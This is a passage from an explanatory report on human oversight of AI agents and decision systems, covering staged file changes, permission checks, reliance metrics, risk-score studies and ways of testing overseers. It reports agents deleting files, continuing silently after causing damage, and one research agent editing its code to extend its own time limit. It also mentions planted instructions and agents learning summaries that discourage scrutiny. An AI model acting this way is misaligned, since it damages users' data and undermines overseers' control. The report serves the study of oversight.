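Permission requests for single commands also fail because a command's text often doesn't reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files or being open to such misuse. One agent tried to delete a file named "~". That symbol also stands for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted the whole directory. In other cases, an ordinary-looking command ran a hidden script. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had switched off approval or approved everything automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports had both problems).

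In public reports of damage caused by agents, full recovery was impossible in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known. Users also can't count on the agent to alert them. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Public reports over-represent disasters, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work on staged changes. Their file system, YoloFS, works like this:

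1. The agent edits, renames and deletes files as usual, but the system keeps the changes apart from the originals.
2. After each command, the system saves a snapshot and shows the agent what changed, so that the agent can go back if something looks wrong.
3. If the agent tries to read a protected file, such as one containing a password, the system stops and asks the user.
4. At the end, the user sees every changed, deleted and renamed file, and either accepts the changes or discards them. The agent can't do this itself.

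The third step is necessary because undoing an agent's changes can't make a leaked password secret again. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes waited for the user, who could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. Reviewing changes this way seems a better use of a person's attention than approving commands one by one, though the user still has to notice a bad change in what may be a long list. Emails and payments need separate treatment. For example, the bank could hold the invoice agent's emails in an outbox until the supervisor releases them.

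People want to be able to change what an agent does, as well as accept or refuse it. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study asked for ways to propose an alternative when the agent requested approval, and to return to the step that went wrong and continue from there. A correction typed in the middle of a task doesn't always work. One developer interviewed for Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that a redirected agent doesn't get back on track, so the developer stops it, rewrites the instruction and starts again.

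The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to stop in a safe state, which takes some planning for an agent. Stopping an agent halfway through a batch of invoices could leave only half of the accounts updated. A safe procedure would first block new actions, then finish or reverse the current one, withdraw the agent's passwords, and show the supervisor what the agent has already sent. The agent must also be unable to change the stop mechanism. Passi and Singh report that when Sakana AI tested an agent for scientific research in 2024, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the agent tried to edit the code to extend it.

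### How people oversee agents at work

A stop button is useful only to someone who can tell when to press it, and people at work rarely watch closely enough to know. In mid-2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent run, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly.

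Many relied on shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, or trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit". Others were stricter. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. These people described their own habits, and most worked at one company, so their accounts don't show how many mistakes the shortcuts let through.

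Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on its ordinary work. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's steps. If they had checked only the final number, they would have approved a method that could fail badly on the next group of flies.

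The same laboratory provides a good example of what to show first. In another task, the agent had to classify a fly's leg as planted or swinging. One researcher, called Ryo in the report, first looked at a simple chart of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. Ryo could check this in seconds without reading any code. But the chart would still look fine if the agent shifted every label by one video frame. The equivalent for the invoice agent might be the total of all invoices beside the total of all payments, which would reveal a missing batch but not two payments assigned to the wrong suppliers.

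In Anthropic's records of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session they do so in more than 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, reports that new users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

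Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, which go wrong more often, or because an agent that doesn't stop for approval may do more in each turn, leaving more to interrupt. The figures don't show whether the interruptions prevented any harm, but they do suggest that designers should make interrupting easy, since experienced users rely on it.

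### Automated checks and human judgement

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual users and small teams. Its strongest argument for the change is that people engage with some requests and not others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of requests for single permissions. A plan is about what the user wants, which she knows best, while a single command is often a technical detail that an automated check can assess more consistently because it isn't affected by fatigue.

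The tester study supports this for single commands. The check caught 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that people approved. People caught only six that the check allowed, so using both would have caught 943.

The check makes mistakes too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. The check sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands control back to the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes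 to infrastructure themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this path gradually removes people from decisions. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly approve a machine's work lose the skills and awareness they need to judge it. They also fear a feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and agents learn to write smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny. Commercial pressure also favors less human involvement. Anthropic reports that business teams using the automated check submit about 25% more code changes.

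The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and the feedback loop is a prediction. The loss of skill is a more serious worry because it draws on decades of research into automation. But it is also an argument against constant permission requests. Someone who approves 97% of them, many without reading, has already stopped making the decisions and gets no practice from clicking. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automating checks that need no judgement and having people review related actions together. The remaining disagreement is about how much real work to leave to people.

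Reviewing plans is not enough. A rejection rate of 39% shows that users read plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones, because many users may only have wanted a different approach. An agent may also depart from its plan. The fruit-fly agent skipped a step required by the task, and the planted instructions in the invoice example reached the agent after it had started work. The supervisor should therefore approve the plan, see what any email or payment would do before it leaves the bank, and check the result against the invoices. An automated check can handle the commands between these reviews.

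By contrast, an automated check can't replace the loan officer's judgement, because each refusal affects a person, the file is short, and she may have information that the model lacks. Both employees need to stay in practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. The officer could decide some files each week without ever seeing the score, and the supervisor could reconcile one batch of invoices a month by hand.

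## Testing whether people catch errors and keep their own judgement

A loan officer may have a clear interface, regular practice and full authority to overturn the lending model's decisions, and still fail to correct most of its mistakes. The bank can only find out whether she corrects them by testing her and the model together.

### The test procedure

1. **Define the harm to prevent.** For the loan officer, it could be refusing someone whom the bank would accept if it had her details right.
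2. **Measure the model alone and the officer alone** on the same files. For her part, she reads them without the score.
3. **Seed known errors.** The bank plants mistakes whose right answer it knows among ordinary files, about as often as real ones occur.
4. **Measure the pair.** The bank counts the errors she corrects and the correct decisions she wrongly reverses.
5. **Repeat the test** after a few months of use, and whenever the provider retrains the model.

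Gaube and colleagues describe three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, so the test should measure how quickly and safely they do it. In error detection, the person finds wrong outputs and overrides them. In synergy, the person corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones unchanged so reliably that the person and system together do better than either would alone.

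Seeding the errors takes the most care. The bank can copy real files, so that the test doesn't harm real applicants, and then replace a current income with an old one, delete a guarantor, or use self-employed applicants whom the model scores badly. The planted errors should be about as hard to spot as real ones, because even a careless officer would notice an income of €3.

The rate of seeded errors matters because people search harder when they expect to find something. This may partly explain why the volunteers in the approval-screen study did better than Anthropic's testers. But a realistic rate makes the test long. If the officer catches 4 of 10 seeded errors, the margin of error on her 40% is about 30 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 92 seeded errors, which requires more than 1,800 files at 5 errors per 100 files. The bank can pool results from several officers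 over several weeks to get a figure for the whole team, but it will then know less about each officer.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. An overseer corrects 40% of the errors but also reverses 3% of the 950 correct decisions.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| The system's errors that remain | 50 | 30 |
| Errors the overseer adds | 0 | 28.5 |
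| Total | 50 | 58.5 |

Her review makes the result worse, although she catches a good share of the errors and is right about 97% of the correct decisions. She removes 20 errors, so she can afford at most 20 wrong reversals in 950, or about 2.1%. In general, if the system's error rate is e, the overseer corrects a share c of the errors, and she wrongly reverses a share r of the correct decisions, review reduces the number of errors only if

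r < c × e / (1 − e)

The limit gets stricter as the system improves. In this example, an overseer who wrongly reverses 1% of correct decisions helps, because she removes 20 errors and adds 9.5. If the provider then cuts the system's errors to 10 in 1,000 and her own rates stay the same, she removes 4 and adds 9.9. She now adds more errors than she removes, so the bank should repeat the test after retraining.

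The formula counts all errors equally. If a missed error does three times as much harm as a wrong reversal, the overseer can make three times as many wrong reversals before review stops being worthwhile. In the first example, that raises the limit to about 6.3%. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster. The bank should therefore decide how much weight to give each kind of error before it sees the results.

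One way to reduce wrong reversals is to send the overseer only the doubtful cases. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI agents that audit hospital records. The agent gives a verdict and a confidence level for each case, and a rule decides which verdicts go to a clinician. The researchers choose the cheapest rule that reaches a target accuracy on one set of cases, then check it unchanged on a separate set.

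The study compared 16 agent systems on 750 cases. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. But to reach 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The method relies on an assumption about how well reviewers perform, so a hospital would still have to test its own clinicians.

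### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both can be written as rates:

- over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice
- under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

The overseer in the first example has an over-reliance rate of 60% and an under-reliance rate of 3%. Her appropriate reliance rate is 94.15%, which is the share of all advice that she handles correctly, by following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. That figure is misleading on its own, because someone who approved everything without reading it would score 95%. A report should always give the over-reliance and under-reliance rates separately.

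These rates also mix up advice that changed somebody's mind with advice she already agreed with. If the officer would have refused an applicant anyway, her agreement with the model's refusal shows nothing about reliance. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use an established pair of measures that avoids this. Each person records a judgement, sees the advice and then decides. The measures count only cases where the first judgement and the advice differed and one of them was right:

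- **relative self-reliance** = the share of cases in which she kept her answer, when she was right and the advice was wrong
- **relative AI reliance** = the share of cases in which she switched, when she was wrong and the advice was right

Suppose the loan officer was right and the model wrong on 20 files, and she kept her answer on 8, so her relative self-reliance is 0.40. On 40 other files she was wrong and the model right, and she switched on 30, so her relative AI reliance is 0.75. But she also switched on 60% of the files where she had been right. Someone who switched at random would have scores that add up to 1 on average. Hers add up to 1.15, so she is only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

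But the first judgement may not stay independent. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, 46 people decided whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, with advice from a model trained on either balanced data or data with too many dengue cases. The researchers realised that repeated advice could influence people's judgements even before they saw the next piece of advice. In the same way, the first judgements of an officer who has used the lending model for a year may have moved towards the model's advice. The bank should therefore compare them with those she made before using the model, or with those of a colleague who has never used it.

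Results from different studies are hard to compare. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, but no agreement on which measure to use. Twenty of the 22 used novices as participants. Attempts to improve reliance had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

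### Pairs compared with the better of the two alone

The largest body of evidence concerns task performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. It expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, which measures a gap in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be pooled.

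On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a plausible range from −0.39 to −0.07). Which comparison matters depends on the alternative. If the law requires a person to decide, the bank should compare her decisions with and without the model. If the bank already uses the model and wants to know whether a reviewer makes it safer, it should compare the pair with the model alone.

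The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns with the same screen and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
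| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This supports Bainbridge's objection to having people check a machine that outperforms them, at least when they have no information of their own.

The kind of task mattered too. Pairs lost performance when they chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed to gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Most oversight, including the loan officer's, is a choice between fixed options.

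In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. On average, these showed a small gain, which could be due to chance. The bank could try such a split by having the officer check only whether the inputs are true and then having the model rescore the corrected file.

Later work has not overturned the main result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect, which might have meant the problem was fading. But in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Dividing the work was associated with better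 results on both comparisons.

AI agents did the searching, reading and calculating for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand. The comparison with the better of the person or the AI working alone rests on 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments test the AI alone. Both analyses measure performance on tasks set by researchers, not harm prevented at work.

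### Risk scores in pretrial decisions

American courts provide some of the best evidence on how people make decisions when they are given a score. Before trial, a judge has to predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released.

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) gave this task to 554 members of the public. Each participant read 25 profiles of real defendants and estimated the risk in steps of 10 percentage points. Courts had released these defendants, so the researchers knew what had happened. A random group of participants also saw a model's score. In the table, the reward ranges from 0 for the worst possible estimate to 1 for a perfect one. A false positive is a defendant who did nothing wrong but whose estimated risk was high.

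| Who estimated the risk | Average reward | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the model's score helped people, but most would have done better by copying it. Only 23.7% of those who saw the score did better than the model. More confident participants did slightly worse, and participants' ratings of the model's accuracy had no detectable relationship to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases.

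People also used the score differently depending on race, which an audit of the model alone would have missed. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its upward influence on their estimates was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants also gave estimates above the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Much of this second gap arose because people counted facts, such as previous arrests, that the model had already included.

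*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen) describes a second experiment that added loan applications and tried several ways of presenting the score. Almost all of them made people more accurate, but none made people rely on the score more when it was more accurate, and none removed the racial bias. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) adds that a score can change how heavily officials weigh risk against their other aims, which amounts to changing policy without public debate.

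The participants in these experiments were not judges or loan officers, and results from real courts differ. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation either to release the defendant without payment or to demand cash bail.

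As with the bank's refused applicants, nobody finds out how a defendant would have behaved after the opposite decision. But random assignment still lets us compare two ways of deciding. Suppose the bank splits 2,000 applicants at random and shows officers the score for half of them. With the score, officers accept 690 people who repay and 45 who default. Without it, they accept 680 who repay and 40 who default. Each half contains about the same number of reliable people, so showing the score prevented about 10 wrong refusals and added 5 bad loans. The bank can therefore tell which method made fewer mistakes, even though it doesn't know how many reliable people it refused. Applicants must not know which group they are in, because that might affect how they behave.

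In Wisconsin, the recommendation had little effect on the judge's decisions, which matched it in 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in about 76% when the judge had. Seeing it did not significantly reduce the rate of wrong decisions. Following the recommendation every time would have led to worse decisions than the judge's own, mainly because the system recommended bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

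*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares the overrides of each judge in a large American city with what the city's algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. It estimates that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. It also estimates that nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

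Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, and they had similar years of experience. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

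An average over all overseers would have hidden that 10%. A bank that gives each officer enough seeded files could find its own equivalent group, learn what those officers look at, and give them the difficult cases.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges, finds no sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Judges often override the scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence shrank over time. Radiologists reading mammograms and testers approving commands, however, did rely too much on the system. An organisation can't assume which way its own staff will err, so it has to measure both how often they accept wrong outputs and how often they override correct ones.

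### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

Showing people why a system gave its advice might reduce over-reliance. Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. The researchers chose an AI roughly as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other.

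People who saw the AI's advice and its confidence were more accurate than the AI or people working alone. On beer reviews they reached 89%, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people without help. Adding an explanation did not improve accuracy further on any of the tasks, even when an expert had written it. On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more likely to agree with it, so they were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

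Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by treating reliance as a choice about effort. In their experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard to do alone. When explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-relied more. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

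The two results are compatible. An explanation helps if checking it is much easier than doing the task again. Highlighted words in a beer review don't save any work, because the reader still has to judge the whole review. But a person can easily check the statement "The model used an income of €31,000" against a payslip for €42,000. A chart of 20 Shapley values is much harder to check, and the formula in the apartment-price experiments even distracted people from an obvious oddity.

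The overall statistics don't show clearly whether explanations help either. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in their first analysis. In their second, AI improved on the results of people working alone by more when it came with explanations, but the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. A bank that wants to add an explanation to the officer's screen should test the screen with and without it, and report the results separately for files where the model is right and files where it is wrong. Otherwise, an explanation that only makes officers agree with the model more often will look like an improvement as long as most of the advice is good.

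### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a co-author of the pretrial experiments, drew a broader conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government, and argued as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
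2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't.
3. The requirement therefore gives false reassurance. Agencies can adopt an algorithm that would otherwise be too flawed or controversial, because a person supposedly has the last word.
4. When the algorithm does harm, its vendor and the agency can blame that person, who had little real control over it.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's case before anyone approved the system.

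Defenders of oversight reply that many of the failures come from how organisations set up the job. An officer with 15 seconds per file, no payslip to check and a manager who dislikes overrides will fail, which is consistent with Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. Gaube and colleagues say organisations must supply time, resources and clearly assigned responsibilities, among other things. They share Green's concern that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The legal scholar Johann Laux, one of Gaube's co-authors, has argued separately that institutions should treat overseers as fallible and build in checks on them, such as collective decisions and limits on how long anyone holds the role.

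Oversight can work. People beat the AI at identifying birds and improved further with its help, and a tenth of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study added real knowledge. But these results don't justify a policy that merely requires a person to be present. More time isn't always enough either, because an overseer with no information beyond the model's inputs may use it to talk herself into wrongly overriding the model.

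Both sides would accept oversight that has passed a test, but they disagree about what to do before that. Green would keep the system out of use until there is evidence that the oversight works, whereas a defender might deploy it with a well-supported overseer and test the oversight during use. Testing during use seems fine for a tool that sorts a bank's post, but Green's order seems better for one that decides who goes to jail or loses their benefits, because the people harmed during the trial period can't get that time back.

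An overseer can also be worth having for reasons an error count doesn't measure. An applicant the bank refuses may want a person to hear her side, whether or not this changes the average error rate. This concerns her agency, which the bank has to test separately.

### Testing agency

Even if the loan officer catches every seeded error, applicants may still be unable to question a decision. To test whether they can, the bank could give 100 volunteers a refusal letter and the papers of an invented applicant. For half of them, the refusal would be based on a wrong income figure. The bank would count how many of these 50 people notice the mistake, how many work out where to report it, and how many get the decision changed. If 40 notice it but only 5 get the decision changed, the problem is in the appeal process rather than the letter.

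Researchers have started to measure how far AI assistants' replies support the user's agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scores assistants on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. Language models write the simulated requests and grade the replies.

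Assistants at the time showed low to moderate support for agency, and more capable models were not consistently better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, so a single total would have hidden that weakness. The benchmark scores are based only on what assistants write, so they don't measure the effect on users. Some of the benchmark's standards are also debatable. For example, a user who asks for a quick answer may not want a lesson, and giving her one anyway may not respect her choice.

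Records of real conversations give more direct evidence of how AI systems affect users. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which Mitchell and colleagues cite, Sharma and colleagues searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, an assistant might write a message to a user's partner, which the user sends unchanged and later regrets. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but even that small share is a lot of people when so many use the system. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

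Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. A provider that uses customer satisfaction to measure agency could therefore reduce people's agency. The researchers saw only the conversations, so in most cases they could not know what people did afterwards.

Skills are easier to test because the tester can take the assistant away. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some of them with an AI assistant. On a later quiz without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The assistant users had not finished the programming task significantly faster. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who had it write the code. The experiment shows that an assistant can hinder learning, but it covered only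 one short session, so it doesn't show whether experienced people lose skills they already have.

A study of Polish hospitals by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggests that using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies might make doctors worse at finding them without it. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the hospitals introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

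The bank can run a similar check with the files that the loan officer decides each week without seeing the score. If her accuracy on those files falls from one year to the next while her results with the score hold steady, the model is making up for a loss of skill, and she will be less able to notice when it is wrong.
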